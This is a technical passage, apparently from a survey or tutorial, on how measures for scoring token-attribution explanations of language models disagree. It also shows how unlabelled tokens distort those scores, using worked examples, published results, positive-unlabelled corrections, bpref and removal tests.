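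C has a higher cosine than B even though B gives "not" a higher score. Because the formula squares the scores, one large score on an unlabelled token lowers the cosine more than several small ones with the same total. If B had spread its remaining 0.60 evenly over the other four words instead of concentrating it on "dinner", its cosine would have risen from 0.59 to 0.80, with "not" still at 0.40.

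Adding a constant to all the scores changes the cosine. Min–max normalisation, a common way of preparing scores, can therefore change it too, because it subtracts the lowest score from all of them before dividing by the range. After this step, C has a cosine of 0.99, A has 0.90 and B has 0.59. A has moved from last place to second, although its tokens are in the same order as before. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take absolute values and apply min–max normalisation when they display explanations side by side. This is harmless for a picture, but doing it before computing a cosine would change the results.

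The last group of measures treats the scores as a probability distribution and compares it with a reference distribution g. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(g, e) = g₁ ln(g₁/e₁) + g₂ ln(g₂/e₂) + … + gₙ ln(gₙ/eₙ)

The divergence KL(g, e) is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Tokens with g = 0 add nothing. If g gives all its weight to "not", the divergence reduces to −ln(e₅), which is 0.92 for B, 1.24 for C and 1.51 for A, the same order as the dot product gives. Equal scores give 1.61. The random explainer does worse, averaging 2.08, because the divergence penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. A score of 0.001 for "not" would give 6.9, and a score of 0 would make the divergence infinite unless one adds a small constant to the formula. The reverse divergence, KL(e, g), is infinite for all three explanations because g is 0 for words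 with positive scores.

A more lenient measure, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call similarity, adds up the smaller of the two values at each position: min(e₁, g₁) + … + min(eₙ, gₙ). When only one token is decisive, it equals the dot product.

Once there are two decisive tokens, both of these measures require someone to specify how the total divides between the tokens. Partial ground truth only lists which tokens are decisive, so it doesn't contain this information. Giving each token half is a guess, and an explainer can lose points for dividing the total differently.

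### The three explanations compared

| Measure | A | B | C | Random explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank, average precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.46 |
| F1, top 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| F1, top 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Dot product, similarity | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Threshold of 0.3 | fails | passes | fails | passes 24% |
| Threshold of 0.25 | fails | passes | passes | passes 32% |
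| Threshold of 0.2 | passes | passes | passes | passes 41% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Divergence (lower is better) | 1.51 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

The nine measures in the table overlap heavily. When there is a single decisive token, the first three depend only on its rank. The dot product, the thresholds and the divergence depend only on its share of the total. The cosine depends on that share and on how the rest is spread. Agreement among three measures from the same group is no evidence that a result is robust, because measures that depend on the same quantity have to agree.

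C does at least as well as A on every row, so none of these measures would rank A above C. The choice between B and C depends on whether the decisive word should come first or should have a large share. Of the three methods that Amara and colleagues mention, a threshold of 0.3 scores B higher on this sentence, while rank and cosine score C higher.

### What happened on grammatical sentences

Three invented explanations show only that the measures can disagree. In an early case with real models, Yin and Neubig applied three measures to the same explanations: the dot product, the mean reciprocal rank and "probes needed", which is based on the plain rank of the first decisive token.

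The labels came from the paper's grammar rules, and the models were GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. The paper tested three standard explainers. Gradient norm adds up the absolute values of a token's gradient. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the token. Erasure sets those numbers to zero and records the change in the output. Each also had a contrastive version, which explains why the model preferred the target word to a foil. The baseline was random scores between 0 and 1. The paper reports 12 grammatical patterns, but its results list 11.

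Yin and Neubig print a separate score for each pattern in an appendix. Averaging the GPT-2 figures over the 11 patterns gives this picture for the contrastive explainers:

| Explainer | Dot product | Probes needed (lower is better) | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradient norm | 0.49 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
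| Random scores | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.57 |

(The counts in the appendix appear to start from 0, so a decisive token in first place needs no probes.)

The dot product and the mean reciprocal rank put the three explainers in opposite orders. Two of them do worse than random scores on the dot product, but all three do better than random on both rank-based measures. The gap between erasure and gradient times input is tiny by rank, so I wouldn't draw any conclusion from which of them comes first.

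The reversal happens mainly because gradient norm can't produce negative scores, while the other two explainers can. A negative score on a decisive token lowers the dot product. The random scores were also all positive, so the baseline had the same advantage as gradient norm. If the random scores had been negative as often as positive, their dot product would have averaged about 0, and all three explainers would have beaten the baseline.

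On individual patterns, dot product and mean reciprocal rank can disagree in either direction about whether a method beats random scores. On one gender agreement pattern, as in "Katherine can't help herself", contrastive gradient times input scored below random on dot product (−0.019 against 0.528) but above random on mean reciprocal rank (0.791 against 0.718). For number agreement, as in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", contrastive gradient norm scored above random on dot product (0.841 against 0.554) but below random on mean reciprocal rank (0.677 against 0.741).

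Yin and Neubig's main claim, that contrastive explanations match the grammatical evidence better than ordinary ones, holds up reasonably well on average, but its strength depends on the explainer and the measure. The appendix covers 11 patterns, three explainers and two models, which gives 66 comparisons between a contrastive explainer and its ordinary version. In 14 of them, the version that scores higher on the dot product scores lower on the mean reciprocal rank, and in one more the two versions tie on the dot product. For gradient norm, the contrastive version scores higher in all 22 comparisons by the dot product but in only 13 by the mean reciprocal rank. For gradient times input on GPT-2, the contrastive version lowers the average dot product from 0.27 to 0.15 but raises the mean reciprocal rank from 0.60 to 0.66.

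They also chose which explainers to show people in a user study. They left out gradient norm, partly because it did worse on the two rank-based measures, although its contrastive version would have been the leading candidate by the dot product. Their other reason was that gradient norm doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the output, which is true regardless of the measure used.

Random scores between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so a sentence with at least one decisive token should have an expected dot product of at least 0.5. Yet the random baseline goes as low as 0.150. The authors must have rescaled the scores for each sentence first, a step that is missing from their formula but needed to reproduce the dot products.

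### How later studies of the same sentences chose

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* kept only the mean reciprocal rank. It dropped the dot product because that measure favours gradient norm, whose scores are all positive. It dropped probes needed because that measure is so closely related to the mean reciprocal rank that it adds nothing.

Yin and Neubig's figures support both reasons. The table above shows the first, and the two rank-based measures give the same winner in 64 of the 66 comparisons, which supports the second. But dropping the dot product also discarded all information about the size of the scores. A less drastic fix would have been to set negative scores to zero before rescaling, so that every explainer was scored on the same terms.

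The same study discarded two of the 11 patterns because many of their sentences resemble "Many people have hidden away", where the model could use either "Many" or "people" to choose a plural verb. With only "people" labelled, an explainer that ranked "Many" first and "people" second would have received half the score under mean reciprocal rank.

In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) instead kept the dot product and paired it with average precision, on the grounds that the dot product measures the total score on the evidence and average precision concentrates on the ranking. In their worked example, "Karla" is the evidence for "thinks" in "Karla thinks about it", and an explainer returns the scores (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1). The dot product is 0.3, and the average precision is 0.5 because "Karla" ranks second. Using one measure of size and one of order makes sense, since neither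 can replace the other, but their stated reasons don't address the objection about positive scores.

The "random" baseline gives every token the same score rather than a random one. With one decisive token among five, equal scores get an average precision of 0.20 if the program treats tied tokens as a group, whereas random scores get 0.46 on average. If the program breaks ties by position instead, the result depends on where the decisive token is in the sentence. An explainer could therefore beat the equal-scores baseline and still be worse than chance.

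They tested RoBERTa, a model that fills in a missing word, on five patterns involving number agreement. Part of their method scores each token by how strongly the model's internal representation of it points to a given word, normally the correct missing word, such as "writes". When they used the word "plural" instead, the dot product reached 0.28 and the average precision 0.50 in the model's seventh layer. They report that this beat every other method in the comparison by a notable margin.

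Abbasi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the sentences test number agreement. The model may well use the same information to choose the verb, but a list of scores for "plural" doesn't explain why it chose "writes". Both measures reward high scores on the marked word without checking whether those scores are for the output the explainer was supposed to explain.

### Measures chosen in 2025 and 2026

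Some of the same problems arise with other kinds of data. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated series of 150 values and added a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, to a stretch of 30 or 60 of them. They measured how well explainers found this stretch by the area under the precision–recall curve, which they chose because it suits ground truth that covers only a small part of the input. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold on the explainer's scores falls, and the area under it is closely related to average precision.

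Random scores get an area roughly equal to the share of the input that is labelled 1, which is 0.2 for the short patterns and 0.4 for the long ones. To compare the two fairly, Baer and colleagues used

normalised area = (area − share) / (1 − share)

so that chance is 0 and a perfect explanation gets 1. A raw area of 0.52 becomes 0.40 for a short pattern and 0.20 for a long one. Even after this correction, explainers did better on the class with the longer or stronger pattern in seven of the eight datasets, so a difference in the chance level can't be the whole explanation.

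The correction works for 150 values but not for short sentences. With one decisive token among five, random scores have an expected average precision of 0.457, well above the decisive token's share of 0.2. The same formula would give them (0.457 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.32 instead of 0.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had a reference that states how much each part contributed, so they could use measures that compare whole distributions. They chose similarity and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for images and curves they added a version of the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that an important element outscores one drawn at random from the input, so chance is 0.5. (The formula they print multiplies the two rates that the curve should plot against each other. Taken literally, it would reward an explanation for giving high scores to the randomly drawn elements, so it is presumably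 a misprint.)

Their choice follows recommendations from research on predicting where people look in a picture. Both formulas compare the two maps one position at a time, so neither result would change if someone shuffled the pixels of both maps in the same way. They describe similarity as preserving spatial structure and the divergence as not explicitly accounting for it, but that difference therefore doesn't explain why one would want both.

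On silhouettes of birds, LIME had the lowest similarity of six explainers, 0.293, while three gradient-based explainers had about 0.38. But LIME came first on the other two measures. Its area under the curve was 0.932, against 0.50 to 0.56 for the three gradient-based explainers, and its divergence was 1.217, against about 1.9.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the high area to how LIME divides an image. It groups pixels into regions, which separates the bird from the background, so the background gets almost no importance. LIME locates the bird but doesn't assign the right amounts of importance to its wings, beak and tail.

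Similarity and divergence may disagree because the gradient explainers' accuracy varies widely between images. Their similarity has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is possible only if many images score close to 0 and many others close to 1. LIME's standard deviation is 0.164, so its explanations are more consistently mediocre. Under similarity, the gradient explainers' high scores offset their low ones enough to give them a slightly higher mean than LIME, whereas divergence heavily penalizes their complete misses. The choice of measure depends on whether a user would rather have an explainer that is sometimes excellent and sometimes useless, or one that is rarely either.

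On the curves traced around the birds' outlines, KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a similarity of 0.007, by far the lowest of the five explainers. But its area under the curve was 0.500, which ranked it above two other versions of SHAP with similarities of about 0.4. On the tables, all six explainers ranked in the same order by similarity and by divergence, with the gradient first and LIME last.

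## How unlabelled tokens change the score

The results for A, B and C relied on assigning zeros to four words that nobody had checked. In a formula, these zeros have the same effect as firm evidence that the words contributed nothing.

The most doubtful zero is the one for "dinner", which B scores at 0.55 and C at 0.18. With that zero in place, C has the higher cosine similarity, 0.63 against 0.59. Now suppose that the model relied on "dinner" as much as on "not". The correct list is then (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), and the cosines become

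B: (0.55 + 0.40) / (0.681 × 1.414) = 0.99

C: (0.18 + 0.29) / (0.458 × 1.414) = 0.72

B is now far ahead, although neither explanation has changed. If the other three words contribute nothing, B overtakes C once "dinner" contributes about 11% as much as "not". In the made-up removal experiment on this sentence, "dinner" contributed half as much.

Zeros can be just as doubtful in published datasets. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) examined a dataset that came with an explicit ground truth. A model trained on it could classify accurately from the foreground alone, the background alone, or both together, so it may have used whichever part the reference treats as irrelevant.

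### Sixteen ways to fill in the labels

A completion labels each unlabelled token as important or unimportant. With four unlabelled words there are 2⁴ = 16 completions, and entering zero for all four is only one of them. The table shows the cosine similarities under eight of the 16.

| Words that mattered besides "not" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.491 | 0.588 | 0.633 |
| dinner | 0.663 | 0.987 | 0.725 |
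| After, dinner | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| dinner, they | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| dinner, are | 0.799 | 0.823 | 0.806 |
| After, dinner, are | 0.904 | 0.727 | 0.894 |
| After, they, are | 0.893 | 0.331 | 0.894 |
| all four | 0.998 | 0.657 | 0.975 |

Across all 16, B's score ranges from 0.33 to 0.99 and C's from 0.63 to 0.98. B scores higher than C in three of them, all of which include "dinner".

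A has a higher cosine than C in three completions, even though C did at least as well as A on all nine measures in the previous section. In one of those completions every word mattered equally, so A's nearly equal scores, which had looked like a failure to explain anything, are almost exactly right.

The dot product scores B above C when the unlabelled words are treated as zeros, but C scores higher in seven of the other completions. Reciprocal rank is more stable because extra labels can only raise it, but it ignores most of the explanation. C ranks "not" first, so it scores 1 however the other words are labelled. B scores 0.5 if "dinner" didn't matter and 1 if it did, so it can tie with C but not beat it.

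It is tempting to conclude that C is probably better than B, since it has the higher cosine in 13 of 16 cases. That would be right only if all 16 completions were equally likely, as they would be if each word had an independent 50% chance of having mattered. Nobody believes this about "dinner" and "they". Suppose instead that "dinner" mattered with probability 0.8 and each of the other three words with probability 0.1, still independently. The three completions that favour B then have a combined probability of

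0.8 × (0.9³ + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.71

so B is probably better. A count of completions shows that the order can change. To say how likely that is, someone has to supply probabilities, and these need their own justification.

### If the labelled tokens were a random sample

Machine learning researchers have studied the same kind of problem for two decades. They call it learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some examples are known positives and the rest could be positive or negative. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed. A patient may still have a disease that isn't listed. Decisive tokens correspond to the diagnosed patients and unlabelled tokens to everyone else.

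Much of this research assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. For explanations, this would mean that every important token had the same chance c of being labelled.

Suppose that a set of sentences contains P important tokens in total. An explainer selects k tokens, T of which are important. On average, cP tokens have labels, and cT of these are among the selected ones. Therefore

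observed recall = cT / cP = T / P = true recall

observed precision = cT / k = c × true precision

For example, if there are 2,000 important tokens and 500 of them have labels, c = 0.25. An explainer selects 2,000 tokens and gets 1,200 right, so its true recall and true precision are both 0.60. About 300 of the selected tokens will have labels. Its observed recall is 300/500 = 0.60, which is correct, but its observed precision is 300/2,000 = 0.15.

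A similar argument works for the area under the ROC curve. With partial labels, this is the probability that a randomly drawn labelled token outscores a randomly drawn unlabelled one. Let a be the share of important tokens among the unlabelled. With probability 1 − a, the unlabelled token is unimportant, and the labelled token wins as often as the true area implies. With probability a, the unlabelled token is just as important a token as the labelled one and merely missed out on a label, so each is equally likely to have the higher score. Together this gives

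observed area = a/2 + (1 − a) × true area

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this formula for classifiers and turn it round to recover the true value:

true area = (observed area − a/2) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.2, an observed area of 0.74 corresponds to a true area of 0.80. A perfect explainer would get only 0.90 before the correction.

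If all explainers are tested on the same sentences, c and a are the same for each of them, so an explainer with a higher true precision or area also has a higher observed precision or area on average. An evaluator could therefore tell which explainer is better without knowing how many important tokens lack labels, and would need c and a only to work out each explainer's true precision or area.

Jain and colleagues also cover labels that are sometimes wrong, which matters here because a word that people consider decisive may have had no effect on the model. If a share q of the labelled tokens really were important, the formula becomes

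observed area = (1 − (q − a))/2 + (q − a) × true area

With q = 0.9 and a = 0.2, a perfect explainer gets 0.85. Wrong labels therefore move the observed area towards 0.5, just as missing labels do.

All of this work is about classifiers, so applying it to explanations is an inference. The algebra carries over, but the formulas describe averages over many examples, so a single sentence with one label provides very little information. Tokens in a sentence are also less independent than patients in a database. For example, if an explainer's scores have to add up to 1, a high score for "dinner" leaves less for "not". The bigger problem is the assumption of random labels.

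### Why decisive tokens are not a random sample

People labelled "not" because a reader can see at once that a negation changes how the sentence should continue. They didn't pick it at random from the words that the model had used. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that most positive and unlabelled data have this kind of bias, for instance because people label the examples that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

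The bias does little harm if obvious tokens are no easier for an explainer to find than subtle ones. That seems unlikely, since a word with a large, direct effect on the output is easy for people and explainers alike. Suppose that 100 tokens mattered, 20 of them obvious and 80 subtle, and that annotators labelled only the obvious ones:

| | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious tokens found (of 20) | 18 | 16 |
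| Subtle tokens found (of 80) | 32 | 56 |
| Observed recall | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True recall | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Under random labelling, recall was the only quantity that needed no correction. Here it is much too high for the first explainer and ranks the two explainers in the wrong order. Scoring more sentences wouldn't help, because labels would be missing from them for the same reason.

The correction for the area under the curve also fails. It assumes that a labelled token outscores an unlabelled important one half the time. If labelled tokens always score higher because they are more obvious, the observed area is a + (1 − a) × true area. With a = 0.25, an explainer with a true area of 0.70 gets an observed area of 0.775, which the formula changes to 0.87. A perfect explainer gets a corrected value of 1.17, above the maximum possible area of 1. An average above 1 over many sentences would therefore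 suggest that the labels aren't random, but an average below 1 doesn't show that they are.

The experiments by Jain and colleagues can't show how serious this is. They started with twelve fully labelled datasets and hid some of the labels at random, so the assumption held by design. Bekker and Davis discuss a more realistic assumption, in which positives that look more like negatives are less likely to get a label. They show that, in this case, the more likely an example is to have a label, the more likely it is to be positive. One could therefore guess that unlabelled tokens didn't matter if they are unlike anything annotators label. But this guess would mostly reproduce the annotators' idea of an important word, and the model may have used something else.

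### How F1 can reward an explainer for naming less

The F1 score combines precision, which missing labels distort, with recall, which they distort only if they aren't random. Suppose that four tokens in a prompt mattered but only one of them has a label. One explainer names just that token, and another names all four:

| | Observed precision | Observed recall | Observed F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
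| Names the labelled token only | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names all four | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The explainer that missed three quarters of the evidence gets the maximum score, while the one that made no errors gets 0.4 because the formula counts three of its correct answers as wrong.

The reversal depends on the first explainer having named the labelled token, so it is another consequence of labelling the obvious. If the label had been placed at random on one of the four tokens that mattered, that explainer would have matched it a quarter of the time, for an average F1 of 0.25, and the complete explainer would still have led with 0.4. But F1 can also rank explainers wrongly when labels are random. An explainer that names eight tokens, including all four that mattered, has a true F1 of 0.67 but an observed F1 of 0.22. It therefore ranks below the one-token explainer, which averages 0.25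 but has a true F1 of only 0.4.

Both failures can occur only when explainers name different numbers of tokens, as happens when a threshold decides which tokens count. If every explainer has to name the same number, F1 rises with the number of labelled tokens found, and no explainer can gain an advantage by naming fewer tokens.

Zhang, Uçar and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Prolific*, observed the effect in a different field, with models that write labels for documents and products. The labels for products in an online shop are search phrases that a buyer might use, and the recorded ones come from buyers' clicks. Popular products collect many recorded labels, but 89% of the entries in this dataset had fewer than five. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaps to which items people choose to look at, so these labels aren't missing at random either.

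Researchers asked four models for ten labels per item on AmazonCat, a public dataset. One model, GROOV, stopped after 2.99 labels on average. It still had the best F1 score on items with at most ten recorded labels, 62.5 out of 100 against 48.1 for the runner-up. This was despite using a version of F1 that cuts each output off at the number of recorded labels, which is meant to be fair to models with long outputs. When the researchers instead divided the number of correct labels by the ten requested, GROOV came last with 24.3, while the others scored between 30.6 and 38.7. GROOV also had the lowest F1 on items with more than ten recorded labels.

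These figures are consistent with missing labels but don't prove that missing labels caused the reversal. An item with three recorded labels may really have only three good ones, in which case stopping early is correct. The shop data provide stronger evidence. People judged the first five phrases that the paper's model wrote for each item in samples of 100, and found between 94% and 98% of the phrases relevant. The model's precision against the recorded labels was only 46% on items with few labels and 63% on items with many. The two evaluations used different samples and cut-offs, but the gap is so large that many of the supposed errors must have been good phrases.

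GROOV's short outputs correspond to explainers that highlight very few words. F1 is calculated the same way in both cases, but it is still an inference that the same thing happens with explanations. The paper's alternative is to divide by the number of requested labels, so that stopping early no longer raises the score. This still counts every unrecorded label as a failure, so with one decisive token and five requested ones, no explainer could score above 0.2.

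### Scoring decisive and remaining tokens separately

Amara and colleagues suggest comparing the decisive tokens and the remaining tokens separately. This is easy for the decisive tokens, since the dot product already gives their share.

The remaining tokens are harder to evaluate because they have no labels to compare the scores with. When the scores sum to 1, the total for these tokens adds no information, since it is just 1 minus the score for "not", which is 0.60 for B and 0.71 for C. An evaluator can still describe how each explainer spread this total. B gave 0.55 of its 0.60 to "dinner", whereas C divided its 0.71 almost equally among the four words. This shows that the two explanations disagree about "dinner" in particular, which a single cosine would not reveal, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

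Amara and colleagues propose a similar split for pairs of sentences. They separate the words that changed from those that stayed the same and compute how similar the two explanations are on each part. This gives the unchanged words a rough reference, since one might expect their scores to stay about the same when a harmless rewording doesn't change the model's prediction. However, an explainer that always gives these words equal scores would pass perfectly, so the test measures consistency and not accuracy.

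Separate scoring keeps the unlabelled tokens from lowering the score for the decisive ones, and it shows where evidence is missing. It can't establish whether the scores of the unlabelled tokens are accurate.

### Leaving the unlabelled tokens out

Another option is to ignore the unlabelled tokens. Researchers who test search engines faced a similar problem long before anyone explained language models. They judge an engine by whether it ranks relevant documents near the top, but their collections are too large for people to read every document. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) describes typical collections of about 800,000 documents, of which people judged only 1,000 to 2,000 per topic. Standard measures such as average precision treated the rest as irrelevant, just as a list of zeros treats unlabelled tokens as unimportant.

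Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref, short for binary preference, which uses only the documents that someone has judged. For each relevant document, it counts how many documents judged irrelevant rank above it:

bpref = (1/R) × sum over the relevant documents of (1 − higher/R)

Here R is the number of relevant documents, and "higher" counts how many of the R highest-ranked irrelevant documents come before the relevant one. For tokens, suppose that two are decisive and two are known not to matter. An explainer ranks a decisive token first, an unimportant one second, the other decisive token third and the other unimportant one last. The first decisive token contributes 1 and the second 1 − 1/2, so bpref, the average of the two, is 0.75. Any number of unlabelled tokens could appear anywhere in this ranking without changing the result.

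To test the measure, they randomly deleted more and more of the judgements in three existing collections and checked whether the ranking of the search systems changed. They treated two rankings as equivalent if their rank correlation was above 0.9. With a variant of bpref, the correlation stayed above 0.9 until only 25% of the judgements remained in one collection and until 50% remained in the noisiest. With average precision, the ranking changed after fewer deletions.

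However, bpref needs documents that people have judged irrelevant. Its counterpart for explanations needs tokens known not to matter, and ordinary text often has none. The dinner sentence has none, so no such token can outrank "not", and A, B and C all score 1. So does an explainer that puts "not" last. Deleting the unlabelled tokens and applying an ordinary measure to the rest gives the same result, because only "not" remains and it is first in every ranking.

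Knowing a few unimportant tokens would help only a little. With a single decisive token, bpref is 1 if that token outranks all the known unimportant ones and 0 otherwise. Buckley and Voorhees call the measure too coarse when there are only one or two relevant documents, so for those cases they introduced the variant used in their tests, which divides by 10 + R instead of R. With one decisive token, the variant can reach 0 only if at least eleven unimportant tokens are known, and many prompts contain fewer than that. If only two were known, even the worst possible explainer would score 1 − 2/11 = 0.82.

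Their good results also depend on how the judgements went missing. Random deletion satisfies their stated condition that, at a given position in a system's ranking, a relevant document and an irrelevant one must be equally likely to have a judgement. Partial ground truth for text is usually far from meeting this condition, because people label important tokens and hardly ever unimportant ones.

In search evaluations, the judged documents usually come from a pool of the participating systems' top results. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues note in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* that this puts systems that didn't contribute to the pool at a disadvantage. Similarly, if researchers use one explainer to find the decisive tokens, the others could be at a disadvantage. The replacement check comes close to doing this, and it favours occlusion. Buttcher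 and colleagues try to counter the bias by filling in the missing judgements automatically. Doing this for tokens would require reliable examples of words that did and didn't affect a model, which researchers lack.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator can also report the lowest and highest scores possible across all ways of filling in the missing labels. Unlike the two corrections above, this range requires no assumption about why the labels are missing.

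The number of completions doubles with each unlabelled token, so a 20-token prompt with one label has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 of them. Computing them all is unnecessary, because the cosine depends only on how many tokens a completion adds and their total score. For each number of added tokens, adding the highest-scoring tokens gives the highest cosine, and adding the lowest-scoring ones gives the lowest. At most 40 calculations therefore give the exact range.

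Two explainers' ranges can overlap even when no completion reverses their order. With reciprocal rank, B ranges from 0.5 to 1 and C is always 1, so the ranges meet at 1, but B never beats C. The evaluator should compare explainers within each completion and report whether any completion reverses their order. For the cosine, this takes no more work than finding the range, except that the evaluator has to divide each explainer's scores by the length of its score vector and then sort the tokens by the difference between the two explainers' scaled scores.

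A more serious weakness is that the ranges are often too wide to be useful. A cosine between 0.33 and 0.99 barely narrows down B's accuracy. The completions still leave out some possibilities because they weight all important tokens equally.

The range shrinks if there are good reasons to rule out some completions. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, do something close to this with computer-generated pictures of simple objects. A network answers questions about a picture, and an explainer assigns importance to the pixels. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the reference is the sphere. But a question about the number of objects to the left of a grey cube has no single obvious reference, because the network has to locate both the cube and the objects it counts.

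Such questions therefore have several references, each containing the one before. The narrowest marks only the objects that the question singles out, here the cube. The next adds the objects to the cube's left. A wider one adds everything picked out at any step of working out the answer, which may include other grey objects. The widest marks everything in the picture except the plain background, which contains no information.

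One of their measures is the share of total importance that falls inside the reference. This share cannot fall as the reference grows, so the narrowest and widest references give its lower and upper bounds for this set. Their other measure is the share of top-ranked pixels that lie inside the reference, counting as many pixels as the reference contains. It can rise or fall as the reference grows, so it has to be calculated separately for each reference.

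Four nested references cover far fewer possibilities than all completions, but each has a reason behind it. The same approach could work for text, though Arras and colleagues didn't test it there. The references could be "not" alone, then "not" and "dinner", then all the content words, then the whole sentence. Their questions come from a program that records which objects each step uses, but for an ordinary sentence, somebody would have to choose and justify the order in which to add words.

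### Labelling more tokens

Every additional label halves the number of completions, but some labels are far more useful than others. For comparing B and C, the most useful label is the one for "dinner". If "dinner" didn't matter, C has the higher cosine in all eight remaining completions, which settles the comparison. If it did matter, B has the higher cosine in three of the eight, so the comparison stays open. Then learning that "they" and "are" didn't matter would settle it in B's favour, whether or not "After" mattered. If the evaluator instead started by learning that "they" didn't matter, B would have the higher cosine in three of the eight remaining completions and C in five. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore identify the labels that the ranking depends on and get those first.

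Annotators must also choose between adding labels to existing sentences and adding new sentences with one label each. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) studied this trade-off in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, for programs that learn to find objects in photographs. They kept the total number of labels constant and either removed some labels from every picture or discarded whole pictures and kept the rest fully labelled. On two standard datasets, training on fewer but fully labelled pictures gave better results. Treating unmarked regions as unlabelled instead of as background recovered part of the loss, but full labels were still better.

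That result concerns training, so it's only suggestive for evaluation. A separate reason to expect the same preference in evaluation is that extra sentences reduce random error but not the systematic error from unlabelled tokens. For example, a thousand sentences with only the negation labelled would give a precise measure of how well explainers find negations, but not of how accurate their explanations are overall.

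Researchers could get the extra labels by applying the replacement check to each word in turn, with the limits described earlier. But if they label every token this way, the reference is itself an occlusion explanation, so they would be measuring how closely the other explainers agree with occlusion.

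## Tests that need no ground truth

An evaluator who can't label "dinner" can still remove the word and observe how the model's output changes. Several tests do this for the tokens an explanation ranks highly, whether or not anyone has labelled them.

### Removing tokens and keeping tokens

The most common test deletes the top-ranked token, then the top two, and so on, and records the model's probability for its original output each time. With a good ranking, the probability should fall early. A companion test starts from an empty text and adds tokens in the same order, so the probability should rise early. *ERASER* calls the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define them for an n-token input x as

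comprehensiveness = average over j = 0, …, n of [f(x) − f(x without its top j tokens)]

sufficiency = average over j = 0, …, n of [f(x) − f(only the top j tokens of x)]

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

We can follow the first two steps for explanations B and C of the dinner sentence. B ranks "dinner" first and "not" second. C ranks "not" first, followed by a three-way tie. A program that breaks ties by position would put "After" second. The probabilities behind this table are again made up, and they match the earlier removal experiment where the two overlap:

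| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Top two words | dinner, not | not, After |
| Drop after removing the first | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Drop after removing both | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Average drop (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Gap when keeping only the first | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gap when keeping only both | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Average gap (lower is better) | 0.235 | 0.285 |

C does better when we remove words, because we remove "not" first and it has the largest effect. B does better when we keep words, because "dinner" and "not" together restore part of the prediction, while "After" and "not" restore almost none of it. If the program had put "dinner" second in C, the two explanations would have tied on the second test at 0.235. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect an explainer that gets their sizes wrong.

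Real tests that need no ground truth also rank explainers differently. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that interpret documents, compared the rankings produced by different faithfulness measures. One measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.65 with the others, and another pair agreed only weakly.

For generated text, Amara and colleagues add that the keep-only test is meaningful only if some earlier tokens strongly influenced the next one. If the next token is "the", the model may predict it from almost any part of the context, in which case every explanation passes.

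### Inputs unlike the training data

The model is unlikely to have seen a text like "Dinner not" in training, so Harbecke's warning about broken grammar applies even more here. Amara and colleagues suggest either checking whether the shortened inputs still resemble the training data or retraining the model.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the retraining approach, calling it remove and retrain, or ROAR. The evaluator computes importance scores for every input in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked share of each input with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. In the paper, training was repeated five times for each explainer and each share removed. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, the altered test inputs resemble its training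 data.

The drawback of retraining is that the evaluator tests a different model. If its accuracy drops, the removed features held information that the remaining ones lacked. If it doesn't drop, the removed features may have been useless, or another feature may hold the same information. Suppose we removed "teenagers" from "Many teenagers were helping" and retrained. The new model could learn to rely on "were" and still predict "themselves", although the original may have relied on "teenagers".

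*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones mattered to a particular prediction. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's results partly depend on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the explainer is. Retraining therefore answers the objection about strange inputs, but it no longer tests whether an explanation is accurate for a particular prediction. Retraining a large language model would also be very expensive.

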